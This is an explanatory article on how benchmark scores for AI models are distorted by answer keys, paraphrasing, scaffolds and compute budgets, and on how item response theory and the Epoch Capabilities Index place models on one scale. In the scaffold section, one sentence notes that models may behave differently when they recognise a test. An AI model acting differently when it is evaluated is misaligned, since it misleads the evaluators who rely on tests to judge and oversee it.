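| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 6% |

The figure for SimpleQA is low because most of its questions were absent for every model, so it is not evidence of dependability. The other shares would probably rise with more paraphrases, since a model that answers a question correctly in ten wordings may fail on an eleventh.

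Two models with the same average can have very different profiles. Suppose one answers 60% of questions correctly in any wording and never answers the rest correctly, while the other answers every question correctly in 60% of wordings. If a user tries five wordings and needs one correct answer, the first model succeeds on 60% of questions and the second on 99%. If all five answers must be correct, the first model still succeeds on 60%, but the second succeeds on only 8%. For a question with accessibility *A*, the probability of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − *A*)<sup>5</sup>, and the probability of five is *A*<sup>5</sup>.

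Real models differ less starkly. Faghih and colleagues looked at 118 pairs of models whose averages were within 2 points, and in 53% of them the model that led under one criterion trailed under the other. Most of these reversals were small, and both gaps exceeded 2 points in only 11 pairs. In the largest reversal, on MMLU, Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B when all five answers had to be right, and 9.3 points behind when one was enough.

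Some of this could have been randomness, because a model may answer the same wording differently on different tries. To check, the researchers had four models answer repeated and reworded questions on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, rewording changed the result more often than repetition did. On TruthfulQA, for example, one of two answers from Qwen3 8B was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same, and 17.2% of the time when it differed.

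Ranking the models by their average score across wordings nevertheless gave almost the same order as ranking them by their score on the original wording, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.99. Wording is mainly a problem when comparing models with similar scores. In 40 of the 164 pairs of models within 3 points of each other in accuracy, the higher-scoring model answered fewer questions reliably.

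### Consistency on easy questions

The stricter standard also lowers the scores of the strongest models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly. When every try and every variant in a family had to be right, they averaged 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%, and Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

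Part of the drop is arithmetic, because four independent tries with a 97% success rate would all succeed only about 89% of the time. The variants also change objects or layout, so the figure reflects both sensitivity to phrasing and small changes in the task. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

The choice of questions also affects scores. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) failed it at least once in four tries. The exam therefore overstates how often models fail easy questions in general. It may also be harder for models that share those five models' weaknesses than for equally good models with different weaknesses. Any benchmark whose designers filter questions against particular models risks adding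 such a handicap to *u*.

### Scaffolds, settings and budgets

Scores also depend on how evaluators run the model. For an agent, the biggest choice is often the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds results back to it. Switching the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, according to an Epoch AI study reported by The Decoder. Even on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that needs no tools, one model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration. Four popular software libraries for running benchmarks use different prompts and randomness settings, so two published scores for the same model can differ even if nobody made a mistake.

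The inference budget, or how much computation a model may use to answer, can matter as much. Epoch AI gives models up to 1,000,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per FrontierMath problem and makes them submit an answer once they reach 660,000. A model that reasons at length may hit that limit on problems where a terser model would not.

More computation does not always raise scores. Faghih and colleagues switched on the "thinking" mode of Qwen3, a family of open models that can write out their reasoning before answering. On MMLU, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 6.2 points and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 7.1. Opposite changes of this size could reverse the order of two models up to 13 points apart.

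Testing every model with the same set-up makes scores easier to compare, but a scaffold or token limit may suit one model better than another. If evaluators instead let each developer choose the best set-up for its own model, the score also reflects how much effort went into the set-up. The first method measures performance under standard conditions, while the second measures the best performance anyone has achieved, so a model can rank higher on one than on the other.

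Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Which distortions evaluators can correct

Evaluators control the questions, the wording and the set-up, so they can repair or average out much of the error from those sources if they run more tests. But developers choose the training data, and evaluators usually can't see it.

| Source of distortion | Effect on scores | Measured size | Who measured it | Can evaluators correct it? |
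|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | Lower, for most models alike | Errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems | Epoch AI | Yes, by fixing the key and marking again |
| Unclear tasks and over-strict tests | Lower, but unevenly | Average up 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified without flagged tasks | Wang and colleagues | Mostly, though audits also flag sound tasks |
| Over-lenient tests | Higher | No general estimate | – | Yes, with better test cases |
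| Exposure to test items | Higher | Up to 8 points on GSM8K | Scale AI | For a time, with fresh or private questions |
| Tuning for reported benchmarks | Higher | 0.12 capability units, not statistically significant | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Partly, by giving all models equal practice |
| Wording | Either way | Up to 15 points for small models | Jo and Wilson | Largely, by averaging over paraphrases |
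| Counting single tries only | Overstates dependable ability | 96–98% on one try, 85.8% when every answer must be right | Kelly and colleagues | Yes, with repeats and variants |
| Scaffold | Either way | Up to 11% on SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI | Only in part, since no set-up is neutral |
| Inference budget | Either way | From +6.2 to −7.1 points on MMLU | Faghih and colleagues | Partly, by reporting scores at several budgets |

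## Placing models and benchmarks on one scale

Even a flawless benchmark's scores depend on how hard its questions are. If one model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and another scores 50% on a hard one, the percentages alone don't show which model is more capable. Examiners face the same problem when students take different exams, and many use *item response theory* (IRT), which estimates the test-takers' abilities and the questions' difficulty together.

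### Item response theory

The simplest version is the one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model. It gives each AI model a latent capability θ and each item a difficulty *b* on the same scale, and assumes that

chance of passing = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model has a 50% chance of passing an item at its own level, rising to 73% if the item is one unit easier and 88% if it is two units easier. The chance falls to 27% if the item is one unit harder and 12% if it is two units harder.

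A record of passes and failures is enough to separate θ from *b*. Among models that passed exactly one of two items, the odds that it was the first are e<sup>b₂ − b₁</sup>, because θ cancels out. If 73 of 100 such models passed the first item and 27 passed the second, the second item is about one unit harder. This estimate should be the same for strong models as for weak ones. The gap between two models can be estimated in the same way, using the items that exactly one of them passed.

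Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook also shows that, under the Rasch model, the number of items passed contains all the information about a model's capability. Two models that each pass 60 of the same 100 items get the same estimate, whichever 60 they passed. The Rasch model therefore ranks models exactly as their percentages do on a single benchmark that every model has taken in full, and it becomes useful when models have taken different items.

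Chess ratings use the same formula. In the Elo system, the gap between two players' ratings determines the expected result of a game, and one unit of θ corresponds to about 174 Elo points. A test item is like an opponent whose rating is its difficulty, and chess puzzles have Elo ratings too. Some AI leaderboards, such as LMArena, rate models this way, using people's votes for the better of two answers. Elo gaps have a clear meaning as chances of winning, but Lewis points out that if your chance of outscoring someone on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, your rating has risen by the same amount each time, but your mathematical ability may not have.

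Other versions of IRT give each item more parameters. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits the first three versions below to tests of mathematics and general knowledge in several languages, and *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) uses the fourth.

| Version | Chance of passing | What the new parameter describes |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | σ(θ − *b*) | Difficulty |
| Two-parameter | σ(*a*(θ − *b*)) | *Discrimination*, or how steeply the curve rises |
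| Three-parameter | *c* + (1 − *c*)σ(*a*(θ − *b*)) | The success rate of a very weak model that guesses |
| Four-parameter | *c* + (*d* − *c*)σ(*a*(θ − *b*)) | The highest achievable success rate, which may be below 100% |

When items differ in discrimination, the number of passes no longer determines the estimate. Suppose two items both have difficulty 0, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other of 1. A model that passes only the first gets an estimate of about +0.4, and a model that passes only the second gets about −0.4, although both score 50%. Jo and Wilson warn that this estimate reflects a different theory of capability than accuracy does, and that readers who treat it as a refined version of accuracy can misinterpret it.

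The choice between the one- and two-parameter versions may matter little for rankings when every model has taken every item. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of AI agents on SWE-bench Verified. The two-parameter version fitted the results better, but the two versions' capability estimates had a correlation of 0.995. Knowing each task's difficulty also allows much shorter tests. When Bulut chose each task to match the current estimate of an agent's capability, the estimates from 25 tasks had a correlation of 0.98 with those from all 500.

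IRT also assumes that items are independent once a model's capability is known, meaning that passing one item doesn't change the chance of passing another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cautions that some AI benchmarks may break this assumption. If twenty items share a format that a model handles badly, the model may fail all twenty for that one reason. IRT would count the failures as twenty separate pieces of evidence, making the capability estimate look more precise than it is.

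### The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, works from benchmark averages, so it treats each benchmark as if it were one large item. Its equation is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of general capability:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>))

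Here *C*<sub>m</sub> is the capability of model *m*, and *D*<sub>b</sub> is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, defined as the capability at which a model should score 50%. The discrimination α<sub>b</sub>, which Epoch AI calls the slope, is higher when the benchmark's tasks are closer to each other in difficulty.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 ECI points. WeirdML tests machine-learning tasks and ARC-AGI tests abstract puzzles.

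| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI distinguishes better between models near its difficulty, but it stops being informative sooner. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that level, the equation predicts more than 99% on ARC-AGI and about 91% on WeirdML.

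To fit the equation, the researchers start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard algorithm then adjusts all these parameters together to minimise the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted scores. The researchers also add a small penalty for large parameters (*regularisation*). Without it, a benchmark on which every model scored 0% would get an infinite difficulty, because raising the difficulty would always bring the predictions closer to zero.

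The scores can't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Statisticians say that the zero and the unit are not *identifiable*, meaning that no amount of data of this kind would determine them.

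The researchers therefore set both by convention, giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 0 is then expected to score 50% on WinoGrande, so 0 doesn't mean no capability. For the published index, Epoch AI instead fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI describes the resulting scale as linear, though that depends on the logistic curve being the right one.

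### Linking models that share no test

Suppose all slopes are 1 and benchmark X has a difficulty of 0. Three models have taken X, Y or both.

| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | – | 2 |
| M | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| B | – | 50% | 2 |

Model A scored 88% on X, which puts A two units above X's difficulty of 0, at 2. Model M scored 73% on X, which puts M at 1. M scored only 27% on Y, so Y's difficulty must be one unit above M's level, at 2. Model B scored 50% on Y, so B is also at 2, level with A, although the two models took no test in common and A's raw score is 38 points higher.

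*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) compares IRT with simple averages in simulations where some results are missing and items differ in difficulty. Simple averages did worse as more results were missing and the gaps in difficulty grew, while IRT could correct for both. But much of the data was generated with the two-parameter IRT model, so IRT had the advantage of using the correct formula.

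In the example, the tie depends on Y having a slope of 1. If the slope were 2, M's score of 27% would put M only half a unit below Y, so Y and B would both be at 1.5. If the slope were 0.5, they would both be at 3. A second bridging model at a different level can reveal Y's slope. A model that scores 50% on X, and is therefore at 0, should score 12% on Y if the slope is 1, 5% if it is 2 and 18% if it is 0.5.

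Any quirk of the bridging model also shifts the estimated ability of every model on the other side. If M is unusually bad at the kind of question in Y and scores 22% instead of 27%, the estimated difficulty of Y rises to about 2.3. Model B's estimated ability also rises to 2.3, so B appears to beat A, although neither model has changed. With many bridging models, such errors tend to cancel out unless the models share a weakness.

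### How well the original fit holds up

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover 19% of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs, and there are about five for each of the 253 numbers being estimated. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself with consistent set-ups. The other scores came from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these do little to connect the data.

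The fitted equation accounted for 86% of the variance in scores, and a straight line with a floor and a ceiling did just as well. The equation placed the original GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65, in line with most users' experience. This is weak evidence for the method, because almost any sensible way of combining benchmarks would rank those three models in that order.

The researchers also tested how much the results depended on their choices. They refitted the equation 100 times, each time leaving out a random share of the benchmarks. The median estimate of leading models' progress was 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 from the full data, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the anchor benchmark moved the capability estimates only slightly. Including models with fewer scores left most estimates similar but produced more outliers.

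So the results don't depend on a handful of benchmarks. But random subsets of a collection share its biases, and the researchers think this one probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A broader collection could give different results.

The researchers think the fit probably overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are. Few models have done well on these benchmarks yet, so most of the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve.

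Treating whole benchmarks as single items also causes problems. The original fit gives a score averaged over MMLU's 16,000 questions no more weight than one averaged over a few dozen. Its curve runs from 0% to 100%, so it doesn't account for guessing. If a model scores 25% on a four-option test by guessing, the fit places it 1.1 units below the test's difficulty (assuming a slope of 1), but the model could be much weaker than that.

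If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit counts it twice, even though no model has answered any new questions. Suppose a model's score on one benchmark implies a capability of 1 and its score on another implies 2. If the benchmarks have similar slopes, the fit would put the model's capability near 1.5. Splitting the second benchmark in two would raise that estimate to about 1.7. The choice of what counts as a separate benchmark therefore affects how much weight each skill gets. Fitting the scale to individual questions would remove this problem, but a benchmark with thousands of questions could then far outweigh one with fifty.

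### Sparse overlap

Comparisons across several years depend on chains of models tested on both older and newer benchmarks, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks once scores are near the ceiling. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026), in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, rebuilt the index with more benchmarks, human test-takers and a separate entry for each reasoning setting of a model. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, or about six scores per test-taker. The rebuilt index includes eight older question-answering benchmarks that nobody had run on a model released after mid-2024.

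Bulut's study of coding agents shows how much sparse overlap can affect a result. Bulut split each agent's capability into a part due to the language model, a part due to the scaffold and a part specific to the combination. Across all 166 runs, scaffolds accounted for 38% of the variation in capability. But 93 of the 111 models appeared with only one scaffold, so the data often could not separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, and the estimated split depended mostly on the statistical assumptions.

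In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped properly, the scaffold's share fell to 14% and the language model's rose from 53% to 81%. The 14% is still a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The full data set was nearly five times as large, but its estimate of the scaffold's share is less reliable.

### The Bayesian version of the index

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the ECI. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes the change as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. The equation is the same, but the new version estimates a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best value. The ECI currently uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

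| | Original fit (2025) | Bayesian version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Result for each model | One best value | An average and a 90% credible interval |
| Random noise in scores | Same weight for every error | Differs by benchmark, and shrinks near 0% and 100% |
| Extreme values | A penalty on large parameters | Prior assumptions about plausible values |
| Models included | Scores on at least four benchmarks | At least four scores between 10% and 90% |

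The original study calculated error bars by moving one model's capability away from its best-fit value until the overall error of the fit rose by 5%, a fairly arbitrary threshold. The Bayesian version produces thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, each compatible with the scores. The share of sets in which one model is above another is the probability that it is more capable, assuming the equation is right.

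Epoch AI rescales every set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Those two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. A wide interval for a new model may partly reflect uncertainty about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The Bayesian version's new treatment of noise gives more weight to extreme scores. If a benchmark's scores typically vary by 10 points around an expected score of 50%, the model assumes they vary by 6 points around 90% and 2 points around 99%. With a slope of 1, these errors correspond to roughly 0.4 units of capability at 50%, 0.7 at 90% and 2 at 99%. If the noise stayed at 10 points, the error at 99% would be about 10 units, and a score near the ceiling would be almost useless for estimating capability.

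Epoch AI models noise with a *beta distribution*, which can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so it changes such scores to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice.

Under the formula, recording a perfect score as 99.99% instead of 99.9% on a benchmark with the example's 10-point noise makes the evidence for an expected score of 98% over one of 95% about five times stronger. A model with several perfect scores could therefore move up without answering any more questions correctly.

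Old values can also change when new data arrive, because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) warns that all the estimates may change when the set of models or test items changes, although under the Rasch model the gap between two models should not depend on which other models were tested. A credible interval does not cover these changes, because it is calculated for a fixed set of benchmarks.

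### Whether IRT works on AI data

Psychometricians developed the standard IRT tools for exams with thousands of students and perhaps a hundred questions, whereas AI benchmarks usually have thousands of questions and a few dozen models. Students' abilities often roughly follow a bell curve, but AI models may form clusters, for example with many small open models at one level and a few leading ones far above.

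Under the Rasch model, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at best about 2/√*N*, where *N* is the number of models that took it. That is 0.06 units with 1,000 models but 0.37 with 30. The standard error of a model's capability depends instead on the number of items it took, and is about 0.09 with 500 items near its level. Typical AI data covers many items but few models, so it can locate the models quite well but leaves the properties of individual items uncertain.

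Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much this matters across 18,000 simulated conditions. They took item parameters and capability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated passes and failures under three common IRT models. Because they knew the true values, they could check how well four methods ranked the models, predicted their performance and recovered the items' characteristics.

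Two of the methods are classical. Marginal maximum likelihood finds the best item parameters by averaging over an assumed distribution of capability. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which Epoch AI's Bayesian version uses, draws many plausible sets of values. The other two can handle much larger data sets. Variational inference replaces the exact range of plausible values with a simpler approximation. The pseudo-Siamese estimator trains one neural network to represent the models and another to represent the items. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks.

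Jiang and colleagues found that the classical methods can become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable methods still run, but their rankings and item estimates can be unreliable when there are few models or when capabilities don't follow a bell curve. An evaluator with a large benchmark and few models may therefore have no method that is both feasible and reliable.

According to Bulut, the study found that 30 test-takers were too few to recover item parameters well, and it recommended that researchers check their own case by simulation. They would first fit the statistical model to the real data and treat the estimates as the true values. They would then generate artificial results with the same numbers of AI models and items, refit the statistical model, and see how closely it recovered those values.

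Bulut ran such a check on simulated leaderboards with 27 to 54 runs, built to resemble the real one. The estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. This is better than the warning about 30 test-takers might suggest, probably in part because Bulut's one-parameter model has no discriminations to estimate. Another remedy is to get more information from each answer. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) does this by extending the two-parameter model to use probabilities as well as passes and failures.

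The ECI has a similar shortage of test-takers. In the original data, each benchmark had about 35 scores on average, and the fit had to estimate both a difficulty and a slope from them. A percentage based on hundreds of questions contains far more information than a single pass or failure, so the figure of 30 does not apply directly. But the fit can easily get the slope wrong for a benchmark that only a few models have taken, most of them scoring near zero, and the error then affects the estimates for models that depend on that benchmark.

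This kind of simulation tests whether the method would recover the truth if the equation were correct. It can't test the equation itself, because the artificial scores come from the same curve that the researchers then fit to them.

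## Why the order of models is recoverable but the gaps depend on assumptions

Real scores are a better test of the equation than simulated ones. But even with a complete, noise-free table of real scores, researchers could not determine how far apart models are in capability without assuming something about the shape of the response curves.

### Why scores alone cannot fix the gaps

Let the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* be *f*<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub>), where *C*<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability and *f*<sub>b</sub> is a rising curve. Choose any increasing function *g* and replace every capability *C*<sub>m</sub> with *g*(*C*<sub>m</sub>). Then replace every curve with a new one, *f*′<sub>b</sub>(*x*) = *f*<sub>b</sub>(*g*<sup>−1</sup>(*x*)), which undoes *g* before applying the old curve. The new predictions are

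*f*′<sub>b</sub>(*g*(*C*<sub>m</sub>)) = *f*<sub>b</sub>(*g*<sup>−1</sup>(*g*(*C*<sub>m</sub>))) = *f*<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub>)

Every predicted score stays the same, even on benchmarks that nobody has run yet, so more data of this kind can't distinguish the two accounts. The models are in the same order in both because *g* is increasing, but the gaps between them can differ by any amount. When *g* is a straight line, the accounts differ only in the zero and unit of the ECI, which are arbitrary.

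For example, if three models have capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 and *g* is the exponential function, their new capabilities are about 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the second gap is 2.7 times the first. A logistic curve with a slope of 1 becomes *x*/(*x* + *d*), where *x* is the new capability and *d* the new difficulty, which is no more complicated than the old formula. If the models came out a year apart, progress was steady on the first scale and exponential on the second, but both scales predict the same scores.

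Restricting the shape of the curves removes this freedom. If every curve must be logistic on both scales, then α<sub>b</sub>(*C* − *D*<sub>b</sub>) must equal α′<sub>b</sub>(*g*(*C*) − *D*′<sub>b</sub>) for every model, so *g* must be a straight line. The scale's zero and unit are still arbitrary, but the ratio of one gap to another is fixed.

Recovering the order of models takes weaker assumptions than recovering the gaps: capability lies on a single line, each benchmark's curve rises with capability, and the benchmarks the models took overlap enough. In the earlier example of linking, A scored 88% on benchmark X, B scored 50% on benchmark Y, and only M took both, scoring 73% on X and 27% on Y. A and B both beat M, so we can't tell which of them is better without a further assumption about the shape of the curves. If B had scored 20% on Y, the order would be A, M, B for any rising curves.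 The data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lack about four in five of the possible scores, so parts of its ranking may also depend on the shape it assumes.

### Three models under five curves

Suppose three successive models score 27%, 50% and 88% on the same benchmark. The table shows the ratio of the second capability gap to the first under five standard curves. The last column shows the same ratio for scores of 20%, 50% and 80%.

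| Response curve | Expected score at *x* | Second gap ÷ first gap (27%, 50%, 88%) | Second gap ÷ first gap (20%, 50%, 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 1 − exp(−e<sup>x</sup>) | 1.4 | 0.74 |
| Straight line | *x*, between 0 and 1 | 1.65 | 1 |
| Cumulative bell curve | Φ(*x*) | 1.9 | 1 |
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) | 2.0 | 1 |
| Log-log | exp(−e<sup>−x</sup>) | 2.7 | 1.35 |

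In the first example, the second gap is larger under all five curves, but how much larger depends on the curve. In the second example, progress is steady under the three symmetric curves, slows down under the complementary log-log curve, and speeds up under the log-log curve.

Each of the two asymmetric curves follows from a plausible account of how models solve tasks. If one slip ruins a task, slips occur at random, and each unit of capability divides their average number by e (about 2.7), then the chance of making no slips follows the log-log curve. If a task instead has many possible solutions, and each unit of capability multiplies the average number a model finds by e, then the chance of finding at least one follows the complementary log-log curve. A long calculation is more like the first case, and a search for a security hole in a program is more like the second. If each task takes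 ten steps, and the chance of getting a step right follows a logistic curve, the ratio in the first example is 2.6, close to the log-log figure.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested two of the five on real scores, the logistic curve (R² of 0.864) and the clipped straight line (0.868). On AIC and BIC, two other measures of fit, the logistic curve was better by 18 points, which corresponds to a squared error only about 1.4% lower. The comparison did not include an asymmetric curve.

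It makes sense that the logistic curve and the straight line fit equally well. Between scores of 20% and 80%, the two can stay within two percentage points of each other, while the fits typically missed the actual scores by about ten. The choice matters much more near 0% and 100%. Going from 95% to 99% takes about ten times as much added capability as going from 50% to 54% under a logistic curve, but the same amount under a straight line.

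### What a shared curve shape buys

We don't need to know the right curve in advance if all benchmarks share it. Peress (2012), in *Identification of a Semiparametric Item Response Model*, proved that test-takers' abilities are identifiable when the curve has an unknown shape that is the same for every item. If each item can have its own shape and ability has only one dimension, the abilities are identifiable only up to an increasing transformation, so we can recover only their order.

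Overlapping benchmarks make it possible to test the assumed curve, because the difference in their difficulty is the same for every model. Suppose benchmarks X and Y have the same curve and slope, and one model scores 50% on X and 27% on Y. Y is then harder than X by the distance on the ability scale between the points where the curve reaches 27% and 50%. If a second model scores 88% on X, its score on Y should be lower by that same distance on the ability scale. That predicts a score on Y of 62% with the complementary log-log curve, 65% with the straight line, 73% with the logistic curve and 79% with the log-log curve.

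A single score without error would be enough to choose between the straight line and the logistic curve. Real scores usually contain some error, and the 8-point difference between the two is smaller than the typical error of the fit. Averaging over many overlapping models could cancel out the errors, provided that the models don't share the same weaknesses. If the slopes are also unknown, the test needs even more overlap.

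Lewis doubts that the curve relating score to capability has the same shape on every benchmark. If every curve were logistic, raising a score from 27% to 50% would take the same gain in capability as raising it from 73% to 88%, whether the benchmark tested chess puzzles, science questions or coding. Lewis sees no reason to expect this. Lewis also notes that some benchmarks look more S-shaped than others when plotted against the ECI, although the data are too sparse and noisy to be sure.

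The way people build benchmarks is another reason to doubt that scores follow a logistic curve. If a benchmark combines easy questions with hard ones and has few in between, its curve of score against capability has a flat stretch in the middle, which a logistic curve never has.

### Strict models and weak models

Researchers can fit a strict statistical model and discard the items that violate it, or keep those items and fit a more flexible model. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive.

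| Statistical model | Assumption about the curves | Meaning of equal gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | All logistic, with the same slope | Equal gains in log-odds on every item |
| Two-parameter, as in the ECI | All logistic, but slopes may differ | Equal gains in log-odds on any one item, but different gains on different items |
| Mokken | All rising, in any shape | None, since only order has a meaning |

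Under the Rasch model, one more unit of capability multiplies the odds of passing by 2.7 on every item, easy or hard. With the ECI, the multiplier varies by benchmark. A gain of 10 ECI points multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper curve.

Lewis suggests that, with a lot of work, one could assemble AI benchmarks that all have the same slope and fit a Rasch model to them. Equal gaps between models would then mean equal gains in the log-odds of answering questions correctly. Relating those gains to the ability people care about would still require a further step. Log-odds are also a choice of scale, and anyone who prefers plain odds can apply the exponential function, as in the example with three models, and describe the same steady progress as exponential.

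Mokken scaling, developed by the political scientist Robert Mokken, is at the other extreme. It assumes that one ability drives the results, that items are independent once that ability is known, and that a more able test-taker is never less likely to pass an item. A stricter version adds that the curves plotting the chance of passing each item against ability never cross, so items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. These assumptions are much easier to believe, but the resulting scale only ranks models, so it can't be used to measure the pace of progress.

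### Whether capability is a quantity at all

The psychologist Joel Michell has a more basic objection to psychometrics, which applies equally to AI. He argues that psychologists assume abilities are quantities, with gaps that can be compared and added, when this is an empirical claim they ought to test. Fitting a Rasch model or the ECI's equation doesn't test it, because both already treat ability as a number one can subtract from.

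The theory of *conjoint measurement*, from the 1960s, provides a test of whether two factors (here, a model's ability and an item's easiness) combine by addition. The test uses only the order of the results. One of its conditions, *double cancellation*, involves three models and three items. Suppose A does at least as well on item 2 as B does on item 1, and B does at least as well on item 3 as C does on item 2. Then A must do at least as well on item 3 as C does on item 1. If success rates often violate this condition, no set of ability and easiness values that add together can describe them.

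AI models suit this test better than people do. People remember questions they have answered, but a researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times from a fresh start and estimate its success rate.

Michell also noticed that Rasch measurements, strangely, contain less information as errors disappear, because the model gets its intervals from the randomness in the answers. The size of a gap depends on how often the weaker test-taker passes items of a given difficulty. If every test-taker passed everything below their level and failed everything above it, there would be no such frequencies to compare, and only the order would be left.

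A benchmark score may not reflect a single ability. Truong and Koyejo compare three accounts of what a score means. It could be the average a model would get over many repeated tests, the model's position on a scale of ability, or a summary of many specific skills that support one another, with no general ability causing them. They note that data often can't distinguish these accounts. Only the second includes a scale on which gaps in ability could have a size.

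### Linking school tests across ages

Schools faced the same difficulty decades ago when they tried to measure how much children learn each year. Briggs explains in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* that a third-grader's maths score isn't comparable with a fourth-grader's, because the tests differ in content and difficulty. Examiners therefore give adjacent grades some of the same questions and use these to put all the tests on one scale, a method called *vertical scaling*. The ECI links old and new benchmarks in much the same way.

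By the mid-1980s, scales based on item response theory suggested that pupils in the same grade became more alike as they got older, while earlier methods generally suggested that they grew further apart. Later studies with better estimation methods found no consistent pattern.

Briggs and Weeks (2009), in *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Modeling*, show how much depends on choices that experts consider equally defensible. They used four years of answers to Colorado's reading tests, from about 56,000 pupils per grade each year. They combined two IRT models, two linking methods and two ways of estimating a pupil's ability to produce eight scales from the same data.

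Growth slowed as pupils got older on all eight scales, but the amount of growth differed substantially between scales. Even after adjusting for the spread of scores, estimates of a year's growth from two scales could differ by 10% to 20% of a standard deviation, when the average gain in later grades is only about 30%. The ranking of schools by how much they added to pupils' progress hardly changed, with correlations between scales ranging from 0.79 to 0.99 and averaging 0.95.

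The order of schools was stable, but when Briggs and Weeks sorted them into above average, average and below average, 155 of the 950 schools in grade 5 changed category between two of the scales. A cut-off depends on distances and how precisely the scale estimates them, as well as on order.

The differences are larger across states. *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (Dadey and Briggs, 2012) compared the scales of 16 US states. In reading, the average gain fell from 0.55 standard deviations between grades 3 and 4 to 0.29 between grades 7 and 8, and 15 of the 16 states showed a downward trend. But the gain in maths between grades 5 and 6 was 0.06 standard deviations in one state and 0.84 in another. The scale features that Dadey and Briggs could identify explained little of this variation.

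Children may learn more slowly as they get older, but the method could also produce an apparent slowdown by itself. Bolt, Deng and Lee (2014), in *IRT Model Misspecification and Measurement of Growth in Vertical Scaling*, simulated test answers using a logistic curve raised to a power. This asymmetric curve generally fits real answers better than the standard curves do. When they analysed the simulated answers with the standard curves, growth appeared to slow from grade to grade, much as it does in real studies. The misfit seemed negligible on any one test, but it was systematic, so it added up along the chain of tests.

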